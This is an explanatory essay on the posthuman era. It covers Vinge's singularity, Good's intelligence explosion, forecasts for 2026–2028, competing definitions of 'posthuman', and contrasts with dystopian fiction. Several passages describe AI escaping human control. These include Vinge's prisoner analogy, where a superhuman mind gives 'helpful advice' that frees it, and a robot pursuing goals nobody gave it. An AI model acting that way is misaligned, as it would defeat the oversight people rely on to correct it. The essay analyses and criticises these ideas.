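# The posthuman era and human understanding and control of technology

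## Where the idea of a posthuman era comes from

The posthuman era is a hypothetical period in which people no longer drive events and minds far more capable than theirs do. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He spelled it "Post-Human era" and expected it to begin very soon after some machine, network or altered human became more intelligent than any ordinary person. Futurist writers use the phrase for a time when people no longer understand or control what technology does.

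Three other terms come up in almost any discussion of a posthuman era. Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work that requires thought when a person does it, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. A superintelligence would be a mind that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. There is no agreed line between AGI and superintelligence, so forecasts are hard to compare.

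An intelligence explosion is one way a superintelligence might arrive quickly. Designing AI is intellectual work, so a machine that does it better than people could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit within four years. If each takes longer than the last because the easy improvements are made first, machines will keep getting better, but without an intelligence explosion.

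Vinge uses "singularity" to mean the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which human models of the future fail. Superhuman intelligence could also arrive gradually, so one can doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion without doubting the singularity.

### Vinge's paper

Vinge opens by predicting that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly after, "the human era will be ended". He sees four routes to such intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might grow so close that one could fairly call the user superhumanly intelligent. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

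Vinge was more confident because he saw several routes, any one of which would be enough. This argument is weaker than it looks because, by his own account, all but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, so a long stall in hardware would have blocked those three together.

Vinge called the routes that combine people and computers "intelligence amplification", and he thought them very likely easier than pure AI because the human brain already exists and works. The projects he suggested included letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and building interfaces that would free users from sitting in front of a machine. He wrote that the Internet was progressing fastest and might produce the singularity first. He had hoped to show that amplification was safer than AI, but admitted that he could not. One early reader told him that amplifying individuals would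 create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge himself suspected that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition.

Vinge explains why this would end the human era by comparing it with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt and sometimes invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a design only by whether real animals live or die with it. Humans can imagine what would happen without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental trials much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. Progress would then include creating still more intelligent minds, at shorter and shorter intervals. To humans, this would look like "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Vinge calls this the singularity, "a point where our models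 must be discarded and a new reality rules".

The comparison gives a decent reason to expect rapid change, but much less idea of what would follow. Vinge acknowledged that he had only analogies for the weeks after the event. He also offered evidence from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it in the near future. What novelists can picture is weak evidence about what will happen, but the wall illustrates what Vinge meant by the failure of models.

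### What he took from von Neumann and Good

Vinge took the word "singularity" from a memoir of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to found computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. This sentence is Ulam's summary of the conversation and leaves open which speaker used the word, though later writers often attribute it to von Neumann. Just before it, Ulam directly quotes a remark that people might one day lose their curiosity about science. The summary does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge noticed this, and von Neumann seemed to him to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential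 to the idea.

In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it has no limit there. The function e^(1/z) behaves this way as z approaches zero. Ulam and von Neumann both knew the technical meaning. If either intended it, the phrase is more about extrapolation breaking down than about speed, which is close to how Vinge used it.

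The idea of runaway machine improvement came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good had been working towards it for some years. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) said that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. The result might be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) proposed first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a baby, and a little more on a baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask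 it to design a larger and cheaper successor.

Vinge quotes the mature version of the idea from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

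That condition is odd because people would have to rely on the machine's good behaviour before they had learned from it how to control it. Good still thought the machine worth building, and opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building it early. He guessed that the first machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that his own theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good thus already expected that people would not understand the later designs, and this did not seem to alarm him.

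Vinge added a warning to Good's idea. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. He thought people could no more use such a machine as a "tool" than rabbits or chimpanzees can use people.

Later in the paper, Vinge gives two supporting arguments while disputing the view of Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, that people could confine such minds and safely use their results. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being held prisoner at home by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over some years, he argues, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. He thinks building rules into the machine's mind would work no better, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able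 than machines without them, and human competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

The prisoner argument assumes that the prisoner wants to leave. The rabbit comparison overlooks that people would choose the first machine's purpose, at least at the start, whereas rabbits did not design humans. Good's 1959 lecture relied on this point. Vinge partly concedes it when he writes that "we are the initiators" and have some freedom to set the initial conditions, though he doubts that anyone can tell which nudge is the right one. Much of the disagreement between the two men is about whether a machine far more capable than its makers would keep the purpose they gave it.

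Vinge expected some warning signs. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused real technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace within months. The decisive step might still surprise the researchers who took it, because they would believe they were "just tweaking some parameters". The posthuman era would follow within a month or two, or perhaps a day or two. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought there might be worse ones. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors, but even that era seemed to him too strange to fit the ordinary frame of good and evil.

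Vinge also allowed that the singularity might never happen, although he believed that if it was possible, competition would bring it about. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, most participants judged that computer hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of up to ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of design, leaving the world with some very powerful computers but no runaway progress.

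### His forecast and those of late 2026

Vinge knew that the field of AI had a poor record of predicting dates. An acquaintance had reminded him that enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. Good had thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before 2000. In *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. To avoid being accused of always pushing the date back, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no probability, and he based the window mostly on the steady improvement of hardware.

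As of December 2026, that window has four years left, and several well-known forecasters place the event within it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the sharpest revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judge that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

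Their main evidence directly concerns Good's mechanism. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was under 4% in the most aggressive of their models.

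AI is already speeding up the development of better AI, at least at one company, but it is less clear how far to extrapolate from that. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a good deal within the year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward one member's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. A forecast that moves this far in three months, largely because of one report, could move back. Recent forecasts have mostly erred by being too slow, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were only a little too optimistic.

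Other forecasters disagree with the AI Futures Project partly because they are predicting different events. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Vinge was forecasting machines that surpass humans, though he had little doubt that these would come shortly after human-level ones.

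Among those who do forecast superhuman AI, the spread is wide:

- Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development, according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.
- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, also worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline.
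- The researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. His median date for full automation is 2040, as reported in Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

Vinge's window has held up far better than Good's date or Minsky's. Even Erdil, the most sceptical of these forecasters, has a median forecast only ten years after it ends. But nearly all of the current argument is about the first of Vinge's four routes, and little of it bears on his further claim that the human era would end shortly afterwards, since a date for superhuman AI does not settle what happens to people once it exists. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across centres on whether a runaway of the kind Good and Vinge described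 is near, and he has come to doubt that this is the right thing to discuss.

### Two claims in one

Vinge's paper claims that in the posthuman era people will no longer understand what is happening, because their models will fail, and that they will no longer control it. The paper rarely separates these two claims, and its comparison with animals makes them seem like one, since a rabbit neither understands human affairs nor has any say in them.

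People can have either understanding or control of a technology without the other. Good's docile machine would leave people in control of something whose principles they could not guess. A passenger in a car whose brakes have failed may understand the situation perfectly but have no control over it. Evidence that people are losing their understanding of technology is therefore not yet evidence that they are losing control of it, and they might still lose control of a machine they fully understood.

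The claim about understanding is also ambiguous. Vinge's novelists failed to predict the era from outside it, but people living in it could watch, ask questions and perhaps follow the answers, much as someone who could never have predicted the Internet in 1950 could still learn how it worked. Vinge comes closest to connecting understanding with control in his story of the prisoner, where the captors lose control because they cannot see what the prisoner's helpful advice is for.

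## What "posthuman" means

Vinge's era is one of several things that people call posthuman. Some writers use the word for a kind of being, and others for whatever succeeds humanity. Many scholars in the humanities use it for a condition that people are already in. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) sympathised with the view that the word often causes more confusion than clarity, but he kept it and explained what he meant by it.

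### A being with greater capacities

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity. By this he means a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds the most that any current human could attain without new technology. He lists three:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive in mind and body
- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as appreciating music or humour
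- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people

Under Bostrom's definition, a posthuman needs only one capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human can attain, though he sets no threshold for "greatly". Someone of ordinary intelligence who was still in full health at 170 would therefore be posthuman. An average student who took a drug and became as clever as the cleverest living person would not be. Existing tools presumably don't count either, since current humans can already do what those tools allow.

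In Bostrom's illustration, your bad knee heals, difficult material begins to make sense, and your friends find you more fun to be around. Bostrom points out that these changes are still within the natural human range. Much later, you celebrate your 170th birthday. By then you have invented new art forms, and you talk with your contemporaries in a language descended from English that expresses thoughts unaugmented humans could not have.

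Writers on enhancement often call the stage between human and posthuman "transhuman". In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, Sorgner describes the transhuman as having traits that already exceed human capacities. Transhumanism is the movement that favours this transition, and Sorgner counts the desirability of becoming posthuman among its key premises. One can use Bostrom's definition of "posthuman" without accepting that premise.

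The definition does not cover who runs the world. The 170-year-old in the story belongs to a large voluntary organisation that tries to reduce the suffering of wild animals, partly through political efforts, so some kind of politics evidently still exists. Taken literally, the definition also includes beings that were never human, such as a sufficiently capable AI or an alien. A sensible extra requirement is that a posthuman must come from humans, by birth or manufacture, which excludes the alien but keeps the AI.

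### A successor to humanity

In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec focused more on what would come after people than on how people might change. He thought that from about 2050, robots with human-level perception and movement and superior reasoning could replace people in every essential task, including running companies and doing research. Production could move into the solar system, leaving the Earth as a nature preserve subsidized from space. "Meek humans would inherit the earth", while the machines expanded into the rest of the universe.

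Moravec calls these machines the children of our minds because, he argues, humans inherit culture as well as DNA. Culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, recently, machines, and he estimates that it already contains far more information than our DNA. With fully intelligent robots, culture could continue without human biology, so in his view humanity's main inheritance would survive in the machines.

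The argument supports calling the machines heirs, but it doesn't show that they would resemble their parents in the ways parents care about. Moravec describes them as sharing human goals and being shaped by human values, but earlier in the same paper he predicts that robots will slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own". If they do, they could inherit all of human science without sharing human goals.

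He also describes how individual humans could join in. A robot surgeon scans a patient's brain layer by layer, replaces each layer with a computer simulation, and then transfers the whole mind to a new body. The patient can now think ten thousand times faster, and adjusts their own boredom to work on longer problems. Friends soon complain that the patient has become more like the machines than the human they used to know. Such a patient would be both posthuman in Bostrom's sense and a successor in Moravec's.

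David Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013) defines the idea of a successor much more exactly. Roden objects to Bostrom's definition because it assumes that posthumans would be better than humans at something humans value. Future beings might lose a central human capacity and gain one we have no concept of. Roden imagines descendants who share thoughts directly, without language, and eventually stop having beliefs that anyone could put into a sentence. He also mentions the Borg of *Star Trek*, a formidable collective whose members have lost the capacity for personal reflection. It would be odd to deny that such beings were posthuman merely because they were not enhanced people.

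His definition has three parts:

1. **The Wide Human.** This is the whole system of people together with their tools, domestic animals, languages, cities and institutions. Something belongs to it if it depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes to it in some degree. A toothbrush belongs, and so does a person.
2. **Wide descent.** A wide descendant is anything that results from a technically mediated process which began in some part of the Wide Human, or in an earlier wide descendant. The ancestor may be biological, technological or a mixture, so an AI can be a descendant as much as a genetically altered child.
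3. **Disconnection.** A wide descendant is posthuman if technical alteration has caused it to stop belonging to the Wide Human, or if it is a wide descendant of something to which this happened.

Suppose engineers send a mining robot to an asteroid. As long as it needs spare parts and instructions from Earth, it belongs to the Wide Human. Now suppose they redesign it to repair and copy itself using the asteroid's rock, and it begins to pursue goals that nobody gave it. It has left the system through technical alteration, so it is posthuman. Its copies are posthuman too, although they never belonged to the Wide Human. A pig that escapes from a farm and lives wild has also left the system, but it is not posthuman because no technical alteration made this possible.

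Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, adds that only agents can be posthuman. Otherwise every ruin and discarded mobile phone would be posthuman, since these have also lost their place in human life. He counts any system that can maintain itself as an agent, even if it cannot reason or speak. The robot on the asteroid would qualify even if it were no cleverer than a rat.

On this account, something is posthuman because of its relation to a system, much as someone is a former employee because they left the company and not because of their character. Roden prefers this account because he doubts that there is any fixed human essence for posthumans to lack. A drawback is that borderline cases are hard to settle, such as an AI that runs its own factories but buys its electricity from people. Roden accepts that disconnection could happen slowly and remain partial, and in the 2018 paper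 he concedes that his thesis provides no criteria for telling when it has occurred.

Roden's test for disconnection still works well in clear cases. In 2013, he judged that AI had not disconnected, because people had to build and maintain it and human artefacts had to power it. By the same test, AI has still not disconnected in late 2026, however capable it has become, because it runs on chips and electricity that people supply.

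### A period or a present condition

Vinge uses "posthuman" to describe an era and who drives events during it. Successors alone would not bring about such an era. If the asteroid robots never came near the Earth, they would be posthuman in Roden's sense, but human affairs would go on as before. A posthuman era could also begin without any disconnection, if superhuman AI made all the important decisions but still needed human technicians to keep it running.

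The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (1999), in *How We Became Posthuman*, uses the word for something else again. Her target is what she calls the liberal humanist subject, a picture of the person as a separate, self-governing individual who owns their own capacities and whose will is clearly distinct from the wills of others. The posthuman is a point of view that undoes this picture. She associates it with four assumptions, which she offers as suggestive and not as a strict definition:

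- What matters about a mind is its pattern of information, so it is an accident of history that minds have biological bodies.
- Consciousness is a minor part of what goes on in a person, although it takes itself for the whole.
- The body is the first prosthesis that people learn to use, so adding others continues something that began before birth.
- No essential difference separates humans from intelligent machines, so the two can join seamlessly.

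A person can become posthuman without surgery or new technology. Hayles writes that even "a biologically unaltered *Homo sapiens* counts as posthuman", because the term depends on how people understand the self. She has caught herself saying that her "sleep agent" wants to rest while her "food agent" says to go to the store. Anyone who thinks this way begins to see themselves as a collection of agents, and to that extent has become posthuman.

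Hayles does not endorse all four assumptions. Her book began when she read Moravec's story of the brain surgeon, which struck her as a nightmare. She asks how anyone could think that a mind would stay the same in an entirely different medium. She wants to keep the criticism of the self-governing individual but put the body back into the account. She therefore uses "posthuman" both for a view she partly opposes and for the version she hopes will replace it, which makes her book easy to misquote. She says plainly that the posthuman "does not really mean the end of humanity" but the end of a conception of the human that fitted, at best, the few who had enough wealth, power and leisure to think of themselves that way.

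Later work in this tradition is often called critical posthumanism. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) describes a continuing "decentring" of the human, which means no longer placing humans at the centre of everything. He adds that at a time of crisis humans have a special responsibility not to "argue themselves out of the picture", so the school is less hostile to human beings than its name suggests.

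In October 2026, *We Are Already Post-Human* (Gardels, 2026) presented a popular version of the idea, drawing on Hayles's recent remarks that humans have never existed apart from their surroundings. People would die without their gut bacteria, and advanced societies could not survive without their chips and routers. If the networks crashed, nobody could transport food, fly aeroplanes or operate the stock market. Gardels concludes that people are post-human because they are inseparably joined to computational media. This shifts the emphasis from how people think of themselves to what they depend on. Someone who firmly holds the old picture of the self would still be post-human if they relied on a supermarket for food.

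### The four uses compared

The table gives what each use strictly requires, leaving aside what its author expects or hopes will come with it.

| Use of "posthuman" | Altered humans? | Superhuman minds? | Loss of understanding? | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A being (Bostrom) | No, though altered humans are his main concern | No, a long healthspan is enough | No | No |
| A successor (Roden) | No, the altered part may be a machine | No | No | Only over the successors' own purposes |
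| A period (Vinge) | No | Yes | No, though Vinge expects it | Yes |
| A present condition (Hayles) | No | No | No | No |

Of the four definitions, only that of the posthuman period requires people to have lost control of events. None requires a loss of understanding, so Vinge's claim about understanding needs a separate argument.

**Unaltered people living well under superhuman AI.** In this scenario, AI runs the economy and the government well. People are healthy and content and have the same bodies and brains as now, but they no longer make the important decisions. This is a posthuman era, although none of these people is posthuman in Bostrom's sense. The AI would be, because of its cognition. It is less clear whether the AI is a successor in Roden's sense. It might build and power its own machines while still pursuing the goal people gave it of looking after them. It would then meet the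 2013 definition, which requires independent functioning, but arguably not the 2018 version, which stresses purposes that humans did not set. The people are posthuman in Hayles's sense, but they already were before the AI took over.

**Enhanced people who remain in charge.** These people live for centuries, reason far better than anyone now alive, and still run their own affairs. They are posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but not by Roden's as long as they remain part of human society and depend on it. Roden thinks a group that came to think in a radically different format might split off. Vinge would say a posthuman era had begun, since he counted altered humans among the superhuman minds that could end the human era. The enhanced might reply that they are people and are still in charge. Unaltered people who lived alongside them and had no say might disagree. The dispute is about whether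 the enhanced still count as people, and learning more about their abilities wouldn't settle it. If the enhancement had only lengthened their lives, they would still be posthuman by Bostrom's definition, but no posthuman era would have begun.

**A lifeless Earth.** If a disaster killed every living thing and left only ruins, none of the four uses of "posthuman" would apply, though in everyday English one might well call the world posthuman because it comes after humans. No being would have greater capacities, and no superhuman mind would drive events. The ruins would not count as successors, because Roden includes only agents, and no one would be left to be in Hayles's condition. The answer changes if the disaster was an AI that killed everyone and then carried on, since that is one of the outcomes Vinge feared for the posthuman era. Human extinction alone therefore doesn't determine whether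 a posthuman era has begun.

A person today might navigate by phone, get paid electronically and be in serious trouble within days if the networks failed. For Gardels, this dependence is enough to make them post-human. In Roden's terms, it makes them a paradigm member of the Wide Human, and they could become posthuman only by losing that dependence. The two would hardly disagree about the facts, since Roden also holds that technology has always shaped humans. The person isn't posthuman by Bostrom's definition, because current humans can already do whatever the person can do with a phone. We also can't infer anything about a posthuman era from this case, since it need not involve a superhuman mind.

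### Arguments that change the meaning midway

Because "posthuman" has all these meanings, an argument can start with one and end with another. The argument that we are already posthuman, so nothing new is at stake, does this. Its premise is true in Hayles's or Gardels's sense of the word, but its conclusion, that superhuman machines would make no important difference, follows only if the premise means that such machines already drive events. The person with the phone and the contented people under superhuman AI are equally posthuman in Hayles's sense, yet only the person with the phone can vote out a government, a difference the argument was supposed to show is unimportant.

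Hayles does not draw this conclusion herself. Techgnosis' *Mind and Philosophy*, a review of her book, quotes her as writing that since posthumanity is already here, "the question is what kind of posthumans we will be", which leaves much still to be decided. At the end of the book, she suggests that "we have always been posthuman". If she is right, being posthuman cannot distinguish the present from any other time, and it gives no reason to expect the future to resemble the past.

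Gardels moves in the opposite direction, from a present condition to something that sounds like Vinge's era. He writes that being post-human seems to place us partway to the Singularity, which he defines as the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines, and that this symbiosis by definition "blurs the line of who or what is in control". But he also uses "singularity" differently from Vinge, who meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence. That could happen without fusion, and people could fuse with unintelligent machines without superhuman intelligence ever arriving. Dependence also doesn't blur control by definition. A patient depends completely on a pacemaker, but the pacemaker doesn't control the patient's decisions.

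A better argument for worrying about control is that people may find it hard to overrule a system they depend on too heavily to switch off, and if it makes more and more of their decisions, they may stop noticing which ones it has made. Hayles describes programs that learn to sort a person's email and gradually take over more of the work. How far this argument applies depends on facts about particular systems, such as whether people can still replace them, and calling the users posthuman does not help establish those facts.

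A related argument is that people were never in control, so they have no control to lose. Hayles offers some support for this. She writes that in the posthuman view conscious agency has never been "in control" and that mastery through an autonomous will is merely a story that consciousness tells itself. She was replying to the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who held that people have a duty not to leave judgement to computers. In her view, his position rests on the idea that conscious agency is the essence of being human.

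She may be right about Weizenbaum, but one can hold no theory of human essence and still want people to keep the important decisions, for instance because they will have to live with the results. Her own main example, from Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on large ships, also counts against the stronger conclusion. When a navy vessel's steering system suddenly failed, the navigators had to work out the ship's position with charts and pocket calculators. According to Hutchins, the organisation as a whole found a solution before any of its members knew what it was. No one person was in command of that process, but the crew were still trying to get the ship where they wanted it to go, and could succeed or fail. Control in this everyday sense can belong to a group of people and their instruments, and the group can lose it, for example if the ship starts choosing its own destination.

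Some arguments in favour of the posthuman have the same fault. Bostrom argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people, but he does not say that the posthuman era would be good for them, as someone might infer. He asks how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and he expressly sets aside risks and social consequences. A posthuman era might contain no enhanced people. Moravec's talk of children could mislead readers in a similar way, because people usually expect their children to love them. The machines would be descendants in the sense that people made and taught them, which is also true of the asteroid robots.

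Roden's work contains a subtler example, because he changed the meaning of his own term. In an abstract, Roden (2011) used "disconnection thesis" for the possibility that humans might be unable to understand posthuman lives or to compare their value with that of human lives. By 2013 he used it to mean leaving the Wide Human, which doesn't imply that humans would be unable to do either. A reader who combined the two meanings could conclude that anything that leaves the human system must be incomprehensible to those who remain in it. Roden rejects this conclusion. He accepts that posthumans might be very strange, but he sees no reason to think humans would be unable in principle to understand them. He also points out that a technology able to create posthumans might create go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

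## How a posthuman era differs from a dystopia

Scholars of utopian writing use the word "dystopia" more narrowly than the many people who would apply it to a future in which machines run the world. The University of Brighton's *Theses on Dystopia* starts from a definition by the political scientist Lyman Tower Sargent. He defines a dystopia as a "non-existent society described in considerable detail", normally with a place and a date, which its author meant readers of the time to see as considerably worse than their own.

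The author's intention matters because readers disagree about which books are dystopias. In Vieira's collection *Dystopia(n) Matters* (2013), Sargent recalls that he read B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* (1948), a novel about a community run on behavioural psychology, as a dystopia. Skinner meant the community to be a good place, and some readers set out to found their own on its model. Krishan Kumar writes in the same book that American students of the 1950s and 1960s saw Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), with its easy sex and drugs, as a utopia. By Sargent's definition it remains a dystopia, because Huxley wrote it as a warning. Sargent compares dystopias written as warnings to Puritan sermons that listed people's sins, described the coming punishment, and added briefly that those who changed their ways could escape it.

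Unlike a dystopia, a posthuman era would be a period of real history, defined by who drives events rather than by how well anyone lives. The two also tend to differ in how well an outsider can understand them and in what sort of ruler they have, though both differences have exceptions.

### Bad by design

A dystopia is bad because its author made it bad, but we would have to investigate whether a posthuman era was bad. Anyone who thought life in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) was no worse than life in the Britain of its first readers would have misread the book.

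In *A few notes on The Culture*, the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks described a posthuman era that he meant readers to envy, and he told an interviewer that he would happily live there. The Culture, the setting of much of his science fiction, is a civilisation of some thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Machines do the manufacturing, and human work is hard to tell apart from play. People can switch off pain, release drugs from their own glands at will, and change sex over about a year. Nobody exploits the machines either, because the computers that run the factories are too simple to be conscious. Banks thought people hate feeling useless as much as they hate feeling exploited, so he gave the Culture a branch called Contact, whose good works elsewhere let citizens feel useful at second hand.

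The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* explains that the most powerful AIs, called Minds, govern the worlds where these people live. Citizens have some say because they can call a vote on any issue. But Fetlińska, in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, quotes the critic David Pattie, who observes that in the novel *Excession* the Minds play out the main plot over the humans' heads. The Culture also keeps order without much of a justice system. According to Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), a person who commits a serious enough crime gets a "slap drone", a machine that supervises them whether they like it or not.

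Gregory Claeys, a historian of utopian thought, suggests a reason to call even the Culture a dystopia. In his essay in Vieira's collection, he writes that very different kinds of dystopia all describe societies where external control, including domination by machines, has replaced human will. People there have lost control over "even the most rudimentary aspects of their own destinies". But dystopias can share this loss of control without it being enough to make a society dystopian. Claeys also describes people at the mercy of a capricious power, and the Minds are not capricious. One can still object that the Culture's people don't really run it, but that objection needs an argument about what makes a life good, which calling the Culture a dystopia doesn't provide.

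### Clear to the reader

An author can't persuade readers that a fictional society is worse than their own unless those readers understand it well enough to judge. In both *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Brave New World*, someone in power explains the system. O'Brien, a senior official in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, tells his prisoner, Winston Smith, that the Party wants power for its own sake. In *Brave New World*, the World Controller Mustapha Mond explains to an outsider that the state has given up great art and free science to keep people stable and happy. Most inhabitants never hear these explanations, but the reader does, and so finishes the book understanding the system quite well.

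Vinge expected this kind of explanation to fail in a posthuman era, but the Culture is an exception. Readers can follow the Minds because Banks gave them motives that people share. They are curious, they enjoy their own thoughts, and they would be bored by filling the universe with copies of a single machine. It would be hard to write a novel about characters whose reasons nobody could follow, so the fact that fictional machines are easy to understand is weak evidence about real ones.

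### Who holds the power

In *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Brave New World*, some people use technology to control others. Orwell's Party watches its subjects through telescreens, and Huxley's ten World Controllers use drugs, conditioning and artificial breeding to keep everyone in their caste.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", shows a world after humans, but not a posthuman era in Vinge's sense, because the machines that take over are not superhuman minds. A company makes robots out of artificial flesh and sells them as cheap labour. The director's wife pities them, and at her request a scientist makes some of them more like people. These robots lead a revolt that spares only one human, a builder. A robot tells him that anyone who wants to be like people must kill and rule, as human history shows. The robots have excellent memories, but after the only record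 of how to make new ones burns, they can't rediscover the method and beg the builder to do it. A superintelligence could presumably have done it without him.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) takes place about ten thousand years after a holy war against thinking machines. One character recalls that people had handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. In this account the masters were human, so the old order was closer to Orwell's world than to Vinge's. Later prequels by other writers added a ruling machine, Omnius, but it seeks to conquer and dominate much as a human emperor would.

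Vinge mentions the ban in *Dune* on building machines like the human mind, and he thinks such a law would fail in reality. Each advance in automation brings so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. The ban holds almost everywhere in the novel because people treat it as a religious commandment, and Herbert could simply stipulate that they would obey.

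### A machine that nobody understands

The hardest case for all these contrasts is Forster's (1909) short story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live underground in separate cells and a worldwide Machine supplies whatever they want at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on the history of music, knows several thousand people but almost never meets any of them in person. She kisses the Machine's instruction book at bedtime. She would like a smaller bed but cannot have one, because beds are the same size all over the world and offering another size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Airships still fly nearly empty because it is easier to keep them running than to stop them.

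Nobody understands the Machine as a whole any more. Its builders left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a part, and the better they know that part, the less they know about their neighbour's. Vashti's son Kuno complains that people made the Machine to do their will and "we cannot make it do our will now". Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine breaks down and nobody can fix it, so the Machine stops and the people who depend on it die.

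Forster's people have therefore lost both understanding and control, but the story isn't about a posthuman era, because no superhuman mind drives events. It is a dystopia by Sargent's definition, though it doesn't fit the usual pattern of power. A Central Committee still publishes the book and can expel people to the surface, but it can't steer the Machine, which has no goals of its own. The people in the story have lost knowledge that their ancestors had and that they might have recovered with enough study, whereas the people of a posthuman era, if Vinge is right, would face something that no human had ever understood.

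### Vinge's worst and best cases

Vinge thought the posthuman era could be "pretty bad". Besides extinction, he raised Eric Drexler's suggestion that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens. He considered how people treat animals to picture something worse than extinction. Greater minds might have many uses for minds of roughly human ability, such as running devices or handling low-level functions inside the greater minds. Some of these might only process signals. Others might seem very human, but with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. They might not be flesh and blood, but they might be the closest thing left to human beings.

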